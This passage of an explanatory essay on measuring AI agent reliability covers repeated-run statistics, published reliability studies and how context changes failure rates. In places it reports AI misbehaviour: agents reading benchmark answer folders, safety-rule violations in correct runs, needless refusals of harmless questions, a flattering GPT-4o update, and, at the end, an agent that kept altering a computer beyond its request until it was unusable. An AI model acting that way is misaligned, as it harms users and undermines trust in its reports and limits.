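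*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) classes a task as consistently solved if every run succeeds. With five runs, about 59 of agent B's 100 tasks would get that label, though B is no better at them than at the other 41. If the tester repeated the five runs, about 24 of the 59 would lose the label and about 24 others would gain it, with no change in the agent. To compare two set-ups, the paper uses McNemar's test, which checks whether the number of tasks gained differs from the number lost by more than chance would explain. The test helps avoid mistaking this reshuffling for progress, but it can't show that any particular task is safe to hand over.

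### Separating runs, tasks and scenarios

A hundred tasks run five times each give 500 results, but these are not 500 independent pieces of evidence about how an agent will do on new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu arrange the results in a hierarchy. A scenario is a set of tools and a starting state, such as a shop's order system. It contains tasks, and each task has several runs. For M tasks with N runs each, the uncertainty in a scenario's average has two parts:

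**variance of the average = (variance of p between tasks) / M + (mean of p(1 − p)) / (M × N)**

For agent A, the variance between tasks is 0.09 and the mean of p(1 − p) is 0. For agent B, the variance is 0 and the mean is 0.09. With one run per task, each agent's average has a standard error of 3 percentage points. With five runs, B's standard error falls to 1.3 points, but A's stays at 3 because repeating the same tasks gives no information about how A would do on others. The formula assumes that the benchmark is a random sample of the tasks that matter, but benchmarks seldom are.

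Ignoring the grouping of runs by task can make a result look much more certain than it is. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and got an average of 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 runs as independent gave 2.5.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent problems from the programming practice website LeetCode, with two versions of the prompt. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.744, compared with 1 for agent A and 0 for agent B. These results suggest that real models are closer to A. But the researchers used a low temperature of 0.3, which reduces variation, and the problems needed a single answer instead of a long series of actions.

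Because so much of the variation is between problems, even unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's margin of error by only 14%. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend two or three runs per problem, enough to estimate how much of the variation is between problems and how much is between runs, and spending the rest of the budget on new problems. This works well for measuring an average, but finding out whether one particular task ever fails requires many more runs of that task.

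Hierarchical models estimate the average and the spread together. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes the spread with a number between 0 and 1, where 0 corresponds to agent B and 1 to agent A. Each task's estimate draws on both its own runs and the results for other tasks, an approach called partial pooling. Suppose the average is 90% and one task succeeds five times out of five. If the spread is 0.1, the estimated p for that task is 94%. If the spread is 0.744, the estimate is 99%, because five successes are stronger evidence that a task is reliable when most of the agent's tasks either always succeed or always fail.

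Testers can also use such models to save money. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) ends testing of a task early once its results look consistent and moves the remaining runs to tasks whose results vary. This is a drawback for safety because a task with a rare failure looks consistent until the failure occurs.

Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on five kinds of business work. The average rose in all five, with gains ranging from 3.9 points in retail to 14.5 in banking support. Pass@20 hardly changed while pass^k rose, which suggests that the training mainly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already do. In banking support, however, the observed success rate fell on 28 of 104 tasks. Some of those drops are probably due to chance, but a bank that upgraded because of the higher average could find the new model less reliable at a task it depended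 on. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) combines results from different kinds of work into a single figure by weighting each kind by its share of actual use, and also allows for uncertainty in those shares.

Replacing the model altogether brings a similar risk. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) separates the sources of variation in published agent leaderboards. Models differed about as much in which tasks were hard for them (a standard deviation of 0.88 on the paper's scale) as in overall ability (0.78). A user who had learned agent A's ten bad tasks would have to learn its successor's from scratch.

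## What repeated testing finds in current AI systems

Three research groups published large repeated tests of AI systems in 2026, each on a different kind of work. Kelly and colleagues, at Google, asked models elementary questions to be answered in one reply, without tools. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, tested agents on web research and airline customer service. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues gave agents everyday errands, such as choosing a restaurant or checking freight charges, in folders of messy and sometimes contradictory files.

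| | Kelly and colleagues | Rabanser and colleagues | Koc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 544 elementary questions | 165 research questions, 26 airline requests | 100 everyday errands |
| Models | 18 | 15 | 19 |
| Runs per task | 6 | 5 | 3 in each set-up |
| Success | Right answer | Right answer, or right final database | Every correctness and safety requirement met |

The airline requests come from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k. The original set had 50 requests, but reviewers found mistakes in 24. According to the *Benchmark* page on Princeton HAL's results site, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

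The researchers also had to repair their set-up for GAIA, the benchmark that supplies the research questions. Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's live dashboard, explains that agents could open a folder that held the correct answers, and that in many cases they went straight to a website with a copy of the benchmark. The final version of the study fixes both problems.

Koc and colleagues based their tasks on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. A typical task has a 43-word request, 188 files, and seven or eight requirements, all of which the agent must meet. The November announcement, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026), covered 53,100 runs of 12 models. The December version of the paper covers 84,600 runs of 19 models, nearly all of them in five scaffolds and at three levels of reasoning effort.

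### Success once and success every time

The best models answer almost all of Kelly and colleagues' questions correctly on a single try. Family pass^4 is a much harder test because the model must answer four versions of a question correctly four times each.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
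| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on family pass^4. If every run had the same chance of failure, Astra would succeed sixteen times in a row 70% of the time, and Opus 23% of the time. Both models do far better than that because their failures cluster on particular questions.

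Some of Claude Opus 5.5's failures are refusals, because its provider's safety filter blocked 1.6% of the runs even though the questions were harmless. Its family pass^4 would be 67.4% without these and a few other runs that produced no answer. Unlike many wrong answers, a refusal is obvious to the user.

Reliability on ordinary simple questions is probably higher than this table suggests. Kelly and colleagues took their categories from embarrassing failures that people posted on social media. They kept a new question only if at least one model on a test panel got it wrong, and applied the same rule to each variant. Sixteen of the eighteen models came out after they finished collecting questions, so the selection did not target those models directly, but it still favored the kinds of question that language models tend to get wrong.

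People also get these questions wrong. Four people tried the original question in each family, with pen and paper but no calculator, and the researchers dropped every family in which fewer than three of them succeeded. Even on the remaining questions, individual people were right only 90.8% of the time, and twelve of the eighteen models beat that figure on single tries over the full set. Nobody asked the same person all four versions several times, so there is no human family pass^4, and the results can't show that models are less reliable than people at such questions.

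Agents are much less consistent on ShellBench's tasks. Across all models and set-ups, 42.9% of runs succeeded. In sets of three runs, at least one succeeded in 59.9% of cases and all three in 26.5%. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average success rate, at 62.5%. It succeeded at least once in 75.1% of cases and all three times in 48.8%, so its results were mixed in about a quarter of cases.

GPT-6.2 Astra took both tests, so its results can be roughly compared. After answering one of the elementary questions correctly, it had a 99.7% chance of getting its next three answers right too. After completing an errand, it had a 79% chance of completing the same errand twice more. This may be partly because longer tasks give runs more places to diverge, but the tests also differ in grading and in how much reasoning they allowed.

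Some of ShellBench's variation may come from the grader. An AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, grades 90 of the 100 tasks, and Koc notes that it graded each run only once. When people checked 278 of its decisions on single requirements, they agreed with 89.9%. Of the 198 requirements it had marked as passed, they marked 12 as failed. If such errors were independent, more than a third of the runs that pass a typical task would have at least one requirement that a person would mark as failed. Koc and colleagues did not compare verdicts on whole tasks, so the actual share is unknown.

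Many ShellBench failures would also do little damage. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group could reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that determined the choice. The agents picked the right restaurant in 828 of 846 runs but passed only 220, and 518 runs failed solely because the answer did not name the files. In those 518 runs, the user would still have received the right recommendation, but without an easy way to check it before going.

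### Which failures repeat

On average, as noted earlier, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from questions that a model always fails. Kelly and colleagues' own figures show that this share varies widely between models. Pass@4 and pass^4 together give the chance of each result in four runs:

| Model | All four right | Mixed | All four wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
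| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.8% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.9% | 24.5% | 14.6% |

Nearly all the tasks that GPT-6.2 Astra still fails are ones it fails every time, so running it again would hardly help. Agent A in the earlier example had the same pattern, always failing the same ten tasks. GPT-6 Luna more often passes a task on one run and fails it on another, so a user who could recognize a right answer would gain a lot from a second try.

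This also weakens one of Kelly and colleagues' conclusions. They write that leading models rarely fail elementary tasks for lack of capability, because family pass@4 is between 99.3% and 100% for the top twelve models. But family pass@4 gives full credit for a family if one of sixteen answers is right, so it cannot show that a model can answer all four questions. A model that gets a question wrong every time may well lack a capability that the question requires.

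Users who want to avoid the repeatable failures have little basis for predicting them, because failing one question only weakly predicts failing its variants, as the earlier figures showed. The original question in a family had the most failures about a quarter of the time, as expected by chance, so the researchers' rewording did not create the problem.

Human intuition about difficulty is also a poor guide to how well models will do. People did best on questions about pictures and worst on those involving mathematics and step-by-step rules, while the models did the reverse. The pattern held across narrower categories, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy. People often made mistakes in logical deduction, which models almost always got right, but easily counted objects in a picture, which models often got wrong. The models did no better on questions that all four people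 had solved than on those that only three had solved.

Different models often failed on the same question in a family. In families where at least three models failed, the question with the most failures accounted for 61% of failed runs on average, compared with an expected 43% if each model's failures fell on a random question. A second model used to check the first would therefore miss more errors than its own failure rate suggests.

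### Vision and extra reasoning

Misreading a picture caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. In 40% of the cases examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, which can make it harder to spot than an absurd answer.

These categories are approximate because Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, assigned them. As a check, Gemini 4 Carbon classified the same failures and agreed on the cause in 84% of cases. The scores are also consistent with the classification, since the nine best models had a family pass^4 of 83% to 97% on text-only questions and 64% to 89% on questions with a picture.

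Extra reasoning before answering helps models much more with rules and arithmetic than with pictures. Kelly and colleagues ran the models at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text a model may write for itself before answering. Going from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Across the eighteen models, more effort raised family pass^4 for counting objects by an average of only 1.9 points.

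For GPT-6.2 Astra, the extra effort removed nearly all of the run-to-run variation but none of the repeatable failure. The chance of a mixed result in four runs fell from 7.2% to 0.4%, while the chance of four wrong answers stayed at 2.1%. This took only a small amount of extra reasoning, an average of 204 tokens instead of 14. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved on both measures, and its family pass^4 rose from 35.3% to 67.6%. Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at either setting.

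On ShellBench, eighteen of the nineteen models also did better at their highest reasoning setting than at their lowest. GPT-6.2 Astra's average rose from 50.5% to 66.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon was the exception, falling from 60.4% to 56.3%. A user who lowers this setting to save money or time may therefore be using a much less reliable system than the one in a published test.

### Reworded requests, faults and stated confidence

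Rabanser and colleagues changed the conditions as well as repeating the runs. They gave each agent five paraphrases of every task, and in separate runs they made its tools fail 20% of the time with errors such as timeouts. They also changed details of the tools' output, such as date formats and the names of fields. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. Their twelve measures fall into four groups, each with a score from 0 to 1:

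| Group | What it covers | Range on the dashboard | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, choice of actions, order of actions, cost | 0.69–0.84 | Little |
| Robustness | Tool faults, format changes, paraphrases | 0.84–0.99 | Modest gains on paraphrases, others already near the maximum |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, a combined score | 0.43–0.84 | Better calibration, uneven discrimination |
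| Safety | Frequency and severity of broken rules | 0.77–1.00 | Fewer broken rules |

Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but carried them out in a different order. The amount of computing they used on the same task also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA. For an office that pays by usage, costs could be hard to predict even when the answers are right.

Harmless changes in wording affected most agents more than broken tools did, which surprised the researchers. Most agents usually kept more than 95% of their normal accuracy when tools broke, while the agents kept between 76% and 96% when instructions were paraphrased.

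Even those figures could hide a problem, because the measure compares two averages. If rewording makes an agent fail five tasks it used to solve and solve five it used to fail, it still scores a perfect 1. Kelly and colleagues' family pass^4 would count every one of those changes against the model. The Princeton measure therefore shows whether rewording makes an agent worse overall, but not whether a user can trust it on a new version of a familiar request, which is what family pass^4 measures.

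Newer agents' stated confidence has improved, but only in a partly useful way. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always says it is 80% confident is perfectly calibrated, but its statements don't help anyone find the failures. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. Discrimination scores on the dashboard range from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent, which succeeds 80.0% of the time, is one of the two at 0.54.

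### Correct results that break a safety rule

Koc and colleagues attached 381 safety requirements to their errands, such as keeping private details out of a reply. Agents broke at least one safety requirement in 17.1% of runs. Of the runs that met every correctness requirement, 11.2% failed on safety, and a reviewer who checks only whether the job is done would pass them. The share of correct runs that were unsafe was 4.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 23.0% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

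The consequences of these failures would vary a great deal. In the freight task, 340 of 846 runs broke a rule against recommending a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or a May payment that included June's charges. More runs, 646 of 846, failed to make sure that someone would pick up a child from school during a work call, but an agent could fail that requirement just by not mentioning the pickup, which a parent would probably remember anyway. Koc and colleagues did not rate how severe the failures were, so their 17.1% is a rate of broken requirements, not of harm.

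Rabanser and colleagues used an AI judge to rate the severity of agents' rule violations. The newest agents broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation throughout. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but on the dashboard, nine of the fifteen agents had an average severity above the value for a medium violation. For an agent that rarely breaks a rule, though, that average depends on only a few cases.

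### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that reliability improved far less than accuracy over 24 months of new models. Their overall reliability score is the mean of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores. It rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 60.3% and a reliability of 0.81 on the airline tasks, according to Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 79.5% and 0.89, according to Princeton HAL's *Agent* page for that model. Most of the gain in reliability came from predictability, which rose from 0.69 to 0.84, while consistency rose only from 0.80 to 0.84. On GAIA, GPT-5.5's reliability was 0.79, which Princeton HAL reports was no better than that of its predecessors.

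Reliability improves less than accuracy across the agents on the dashboard, but part of that gap comes from the scale. The least accurate agent succeeds only 16.7% of the time but has a reliability of 0.69, much of it from a robustness score that compares its accuracy under changed conditions with its own low baseline. The most accurate agent has a reliability of 0.85. Its shortfall from a perfect score is about three quarters smaller than the least accurate agent's on accuracy and half smaller on reliability, so reliability lags by less than it appears to from the raw scores.

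Recent progress can look much faster on a different measure. On Kelly and colleagues' questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.2% on single tries and 54.2% on family pass^4. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 97.3% and 86.9%, so the family pass^4 score rose by about three times as many points as the single-try score. This doesn't contradict the Princeton result, because family pass^4 gives a model sixteen chances to fail and so magnifies any change near the top of the range. Short questions are also easier to answer consistently than agent tasks, and the newest models in the Princeton study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are a generation older than the leaders in the other two tests.

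Rabanser and colleagues answer one objection to measuring reliability separately from capability, which is that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. They reply that current models are far from perfect and are unlikely to become so soon, because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. They add that a model with a high score can still do badly when the input changes slightly.

The other two tests partly support the objection. Ranking the eighteen models in Kelly and colleagues' test by single tries instead of family pass^4 would swap only two adjacent pairs. ShellBench has a few more reversals. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded less often than GPT-6.1 Sol on average (58.8% against 61.4%) but slightly more often three times in a row. The average therefore ranks models by reliability fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how reliable each one is. A buyer who saw only Claude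 Opus 5.5's 91.2% would not guess the 63.0%.

The other objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time would be very consistent but not very useful. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and say that users can leave out or reweight the measures that don't suit their purpose. This is reasonable, but it makes the overall score less informative, because people with different purposes should calculate it differently.

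They also list several limits of their study. It covers only two benchmarks, the choice of measures is partly subjective, and an AI judge assessed safety. They set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. They also used only one scaffold for each benchmark. ShellBench's results suggest this last limit is serious. On the same tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three runs 54.7% of the time in the Codex scaffold and 37.7% in Claude Code.

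## How context changes the chance of failure

SPAR-H adjusts a default error probability for eight performance shaping factors. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, proposed bringing human reliability analysis into AI engineering, which makes sense only if some conditions also change an AI system's failure rate in a predictable way. Most of the eight factors have at least a rough counterpart:

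| SPAR-H factor | Nearest counterpart for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Available time | Limits on tokens or reasoning effort |
| Stress | None clear |
| Complexity | Difficulty of the task, length of the input |
| Experience and training | Familiarity of the setting |
| Procedures | Wording and completeness of the instructions |
| Ergonomics | Quality of tools and data |
| Fitness for duty | None clear |
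| Work processes | The scaffold, and the way users supply information |

Each match needs an experiment to confirm it. The Google test of elementary questions already supports the match for available time, because extra reasoning made GPT-6.2 Astra much more consistent.

### Wording and format of the request

Rewording a prompt changes the probabilities of the next tokens even if the meaning stays the same, so it can change the model's answer when two answers are almost equally likely.

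The effect of rewording a prompt on average accuracy varies widely. *KairosAgent* (2026) rephrased the instructions that told a forecasting agent how to use its tools, and accuracy changed by at most 1.95 percentage points, in no consistent direction. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) made random changes to the wording, which lowered accuracy by 6.9% for GPT-5-nano and 22.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tests differ because a random change can remove information that a careful paraphrase keeps.

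A stable average can hide many changed answers, as with the Princeton study's paraphrase measure. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four AI systems that interpret microscope images of tissue by paraphrasing the questions put to them. It detected no change in accuracy, but between 8% and 23% of the answers changed, depending on the system. Testers should also repeat the original questions, because some answers may change even when the wording stays the same.

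The format of a prompt can matter as much as its wording. Li and Ni (2026) compared two small models on 2,365 multiple-choice questions in *Measured or Real?*. Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 points when the prompt had no solved examples, but led by 16.6 points when the prompt had two. Llama's accuracy fell with the two examples in the prompt, but not when the researchers presented the same examples as earlier turns of a chat.

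Larger and newer models are probably less sensitive to changes in the prompt. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested five OpenAI models on 164 programming problems, using 27 versions of the prompt that varied the output format, the role assigned to the model and the urgency of the request. GPT-4o-mini solved between 70.1% and 84.8% of the problems, depending on the prompt, while the later GPT-4.1 solved between 84.8% and 90.9%. Both models are now old, so the comparison is better evidence of a trend than of current failure rates.

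### Missing, late and conflicting instructions

When a request is incomplete, a model often picks one interpretation without asking, and its later steps build on that guess. Vinay (2025) points out in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* that developers then tend to blame the model's reasoning, although the confusion began with the request.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on the same tasks in two ways, with all the instructions in one message or spread over several turns of a simulated conversation. Performance was 39% lower on average in the conversations. The models' best results fell somewhat, but the gap between their best and worst results on the same task grew a great deal, so the models mostly lost reliability rather than capability. They tended to attempt a full solution too early and then rely on it after new details had made it wrong.

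*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead attributes the loss to models misunderstanding what the user wants. The simulated users never corrected a wrong assumption, though a real user might. When the researchers added a step that rewrote the user's input to make the intention explicit, the models recovered much of the lost performance. The 39% may therefore overstate the loss in a conversation with an attentive person. It is more relevant to automated systems that feed a model information piece by piece, because they don't correct wrong assumptions either.

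Instructions can also conflict with the facts. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and repeated them under five kinds of pressure from the user, each worded in four ways. The kind of pressure made about twice as much difference as the wording (the ratio of standard deviations was 2.1 on a log-odds scale). A test that only paraphrases neutral requests would miss the effect of pressure.

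### Length of the input

Difficulty finding the relevant passage only partly explains why models fail on long inputs. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on four tasks and found that performance fell with length even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information and the researchers had removed everything distracting. Shortening the input reduced the loss.

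*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) gives failure rates for 26 models that answered questions about documents at two lengths, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Every model did worse at the longer length. For most of them, fabrication also rose, meaning that they more often made up answers about things that were not in the documents:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Increase | Multiplier |
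|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air | 3.4% | 12.4% | 9.1 points | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.7% | 53.9% | 12.2 points | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.4% | 52.2% | 7.8 points | 1.2 |

The increases in percentage points are fairly similar, but the multipliers are not. Applying GLM's multiplier of 3.7 to Llama 3.3 would give a predicted fabrication rate above 100%.

A model can become less reliable well before its input reaches the maximum length its developer advertises. GPT-4.1 accepts a million tokens, but in *LooGLE v2* (2025) its performance dropped noticeably beyond 128,000.

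### Quality of tools and data

An agent depends on what its tools return. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) measures this for customer-service agents that must consult a collection of documents. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 39.7% of the time when the researchers gave it the right documents, and 17.8% to 24.7% of the time when it had to search for them, depending on the search tool. Its chance of succeeding four times in a row (pass^4) fell from 26.8% to between 6.2% and 9.3%. Having to search therefore reduced the agent's average success rate by up to 55% and its pass^4 by up to 77%. Better search would still leave many failures, since the agent failed most of the time even with the right documents.

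Tool faults are another source of failure. In *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), randomly rejecting 10% of an agent's tool calls lowered performance at every task length and difficulty, and rejecting 30% lowered it further. The agents in the Princeton study coped better with similar faults, so the effect depends on the task and the scaffold. It should also depend on whether the fault is visible, because an agent can retry after an error message but has no reason to retry after a plausible wrong number. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) makes this distinction in its title.

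Removing a tool may make no difference if another can do the same job. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of 45 hard tasks in its normal set-up. It solved between 34 and 37 when researchers removed its file-editing tools, removed its command line or replaced the scaffold with a version a year older. Without the editing tools, it edited files through the command line. But 45 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect. With the older scaffold, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 61% to 86%.

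### Unfamiliar settings

Unfamiliarity has one of the largest effects on the chance of error in HEART. For AI, this is probably because the training data contained few similar cases. Vinay notes that the resulting answers can be coherent but fit the wrong field, which makes them hard to recognize as failures.

Direct experiments are scarce, partly because outsiders seldom know what a model's training data contained. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) avoids that problem by introducing changes within the test itself. The group of tools an agent should use changes from A to B, then to C, and then back to A. Only 34% of Claude Opus 4.8's tool use was from the right group after the change to C, which was new, compared with 97% after the return to A. The agent did use C's tools but kept adding others, so the 34% reflects wasted or risky actions and is not a success rate.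 It also comes from only six repetitions of one sequence.

### Fatigue and stress

Fatigue, boredom and time of day have no clear counterpart in a deployed model. Its parameters do not change as it works, so its thousandth run of the day has the same chance of success as its first if the software and input are the same. Errors can become more frequent during a long session, which resembles fatigue, but the cause is the accumulated text, and starting a new session removes that immediately.

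Stress is harder to rule out, because people can put it into words. In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (2011), Whaley, Kelly and colleagues say extreme stress includes feeling a threat to one's safety or professional status. Jadhav and colleagues tested a similar threat by telling models that a live system was down and that jobs were at risk. Average accuracy rose from 76.6% to 80.2% for GPT-4o-mini and from 88.7% to 89.1% for GPT-4.1. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, mildly toxic wording lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 2.75%, but random changes lowered it by more than twice as much. These results give no reason to add a stress factor separate from wording. Giving a model fewer tokens to reason with does lower reliability, but that is different from telling it to hurry.

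### Human and AI errors compared

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that AI needs new safeguards because its mistakes are so unlike ours. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, so one calculus mistake suggests that others will follow. They make more mistakes when tired or distracted, and people who don't know calculus will often say so. Safeguards use these patterns, as when casinos rotate their dealers because people make more mistakes after doing the same task for too long. By contrast, Schneier and Sanders write, a language model's mistakes are spread evenly across subjects, so it might be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus problem wrong. The model also sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

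Newer evidence shows that AI errors are spread unevenly. In the Google test, most wrong answers came from misread pictures. Models also failed more often on harder tasks in *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer while other agents interfere with their work. GPT-6 Astra passed 35.2% of the easy tasks, 28.1% of the medium ones and 18.6% of the hard ones. Claude Opus 5 passed 32.2%, 25.0% and 13.6%. Both models still failed about two thirds of the easy tasks, so avoiding the hard ones would not make either dependable.

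The description of errors as scattered is much more accurate within one kind of task. In the earlier results, failing one of Google's elementary questions did little to predict failure on its close variants, and people are poor at predicting which questions models will fail. The point about confidence is also partly right, since agents' stated confidence in the Princeton study was often only slightly better than guessing at identifying failures.

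AI error rates vary with conditions, as human error rates do, but the conditions are things like the length of a document or the quality of a search tool rather than the hour of the night. A manager can therefore keep an agent away from tasks and conditions with high failure rates, but can't assume that the remaining failures will be where a person would look for them. Schneier and Sanders themselves mention some similarities between AI and people, such as giving different answers when a question is phrased differently, which people also do in opinion polls.

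### Whether the effects multiply

Suppose an agent that processes insurance claims fails 1% of the time in ordinary conditions, 3% when the file is very long, and 5% when the instructions contradict each other. If the effects multiply, as in SPAR-H, the estimated failure rate for a long file with contradictory instructions is 0.01 × 3 × 5, or 15%. SPAR-H's correction doesn't apply here because it requires at least three unfavorable factors. If the effects add instead, the long file adds 2 percentage points to the 1% base rate and the contradiction adds 4, for a total of 7%.

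The effects can add or multiply, depending on how the failures happen. They roughly add if long files cause the agent to fail on some claims and contradictory instructions cause it to fail on others. They multiply if a failure requires two things to go wrong. For example, the long file might triple the number of misreadings, while the contradictory instructions make the agent five times as likely to miss a misreading in its final check.

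A tester can find out by running the agent in all four combinations of conditions, with the same claims in each:

| Condition | Failures in 5,000 runs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 1% |
| Long file | 150 | 3% |
| Contradictory instructions | 250 | 5% |
| Both, if the effects add | 350 | 7% |
| Both, if the effects multiply | 750 | 15% |

The four measured failure rates then allow a simple check:

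**effects add: both + ordinary = long file + contradictory**

**effects multiply: both × ordinary = long file × contradictory**

The number of runs matters because the ordinary condition produces so few failures. With 5,000 runs per condition, sampling error puts the multiplied estimate between about 11% and 21%, which is clearly different from 7%. With 500 runs, the range would be about 5% to 44%, which includes 7%, so the tester could not tell the two rules apart. These ranges hold only if the runs are independent, so the tester should use many different claims instead of repeating a few.

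HRA analysts can't put people through 20,000 trials, so they rely on judgment. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* reports that the method's main source documents don't clearly explain where its published multipliers came from. For AI, testers can measure the factors' effects, but not for every combination. Eight factors with two levels each give 256 combinations, which would take 1.28 million runs at 5,000 per combination, so testers would have to concentrate on the combinations that occur in use.

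Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, rewrote test questions to imitate the English of non-native speakers, added typing errors, or did both. On school mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 failed 3.2% of the originals, 5.7% with a moderate number of typing errors, 28.3% in the Arabic-influenced style and 31.2% with both. Adding the two separate increases to the original rate predicts a combined failure rate of 30.8%, while multiplying the original rate by the two ratios of increase predicts about 50%. Across the eight language styles tested, the same typing errors raised the failure rate by 1.8 to 4.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points in the original English.

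However, when people checked a sample from all the benchmarks, only 60% to 73% of the rewritten questions, depending on the style, had kept both their meaning and key information. With or without typing errors, a model will fail a problem that has lost a number, which favors addition. Because the rewriting damaged some questions, 28.3% is also not a fair estimate of how often GPT-5.2 fails real non-native speakers.

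In an older paper, *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025), adding two kinds of distracting material to a problem caused losses 66% larger than the average loss from one kind. If the effects had been additive, the combined loss would have been 100% larger, so the result is consistent with less-than-additive effects, even though it sounds like evidence of compounding.

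Jadhav and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-4o-mini. They added up the separate effects of a structured output format called JSON, an expert role and moderate urgency, and predicted that the model would solve 85.4% of problems with all three. It solved 73.2%, which they call a degradation of 12.2 points. But the model had solved 73.8% with a plain prompt, so the combination mostly canceled improvements that some of the changes had produced on their own. The calculation also doubles any error in that single plain-prompt result. If chance made the result two points too low, the predictions for all eight combinations tested would be four points too high. GPT-4.1 showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

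A similar combination may have caused a failure in deployment, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and the model became excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that changes which "had looked beneficial individually" may have contributed to the problem when combined.

The evidence about people does not favor multiplication either. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with eight developers of HRA methods for the NRC. The developers generally said the formula in their method, often multiplication, was a historical convention. Experiments that exposed people to two adverse conditions at once, such as heat and noise, mostly found that the effects added. IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC's newer method,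 adds the effects of most factors before applying them to the base rate. In the insurance example, it would use a multiplier of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and give 7%, less than half of SPAR-H's 15%.

If nobody has tested a combination, calculating the chance of failure with both formulas at least shows how much it depends on which one is used. But GPT-4o-mini's results show that neither formula gives a safe upper limit. Analysts also need to avoid counting one cause twice, as Whaley and colleagues warn for SPAR-H. For example, a conversation with many turns is also a long input, so a penalty measured for the conversation already includes some of the penalty for length.

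### An error-forcing context on a home network

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris didn't know the address of a desktop computer on his network, so he asked an agent based on a Claude model to connect to it. He then walked away and forgot about the agent. It went on to change the system in ways he had not intended and left the computer unusable.

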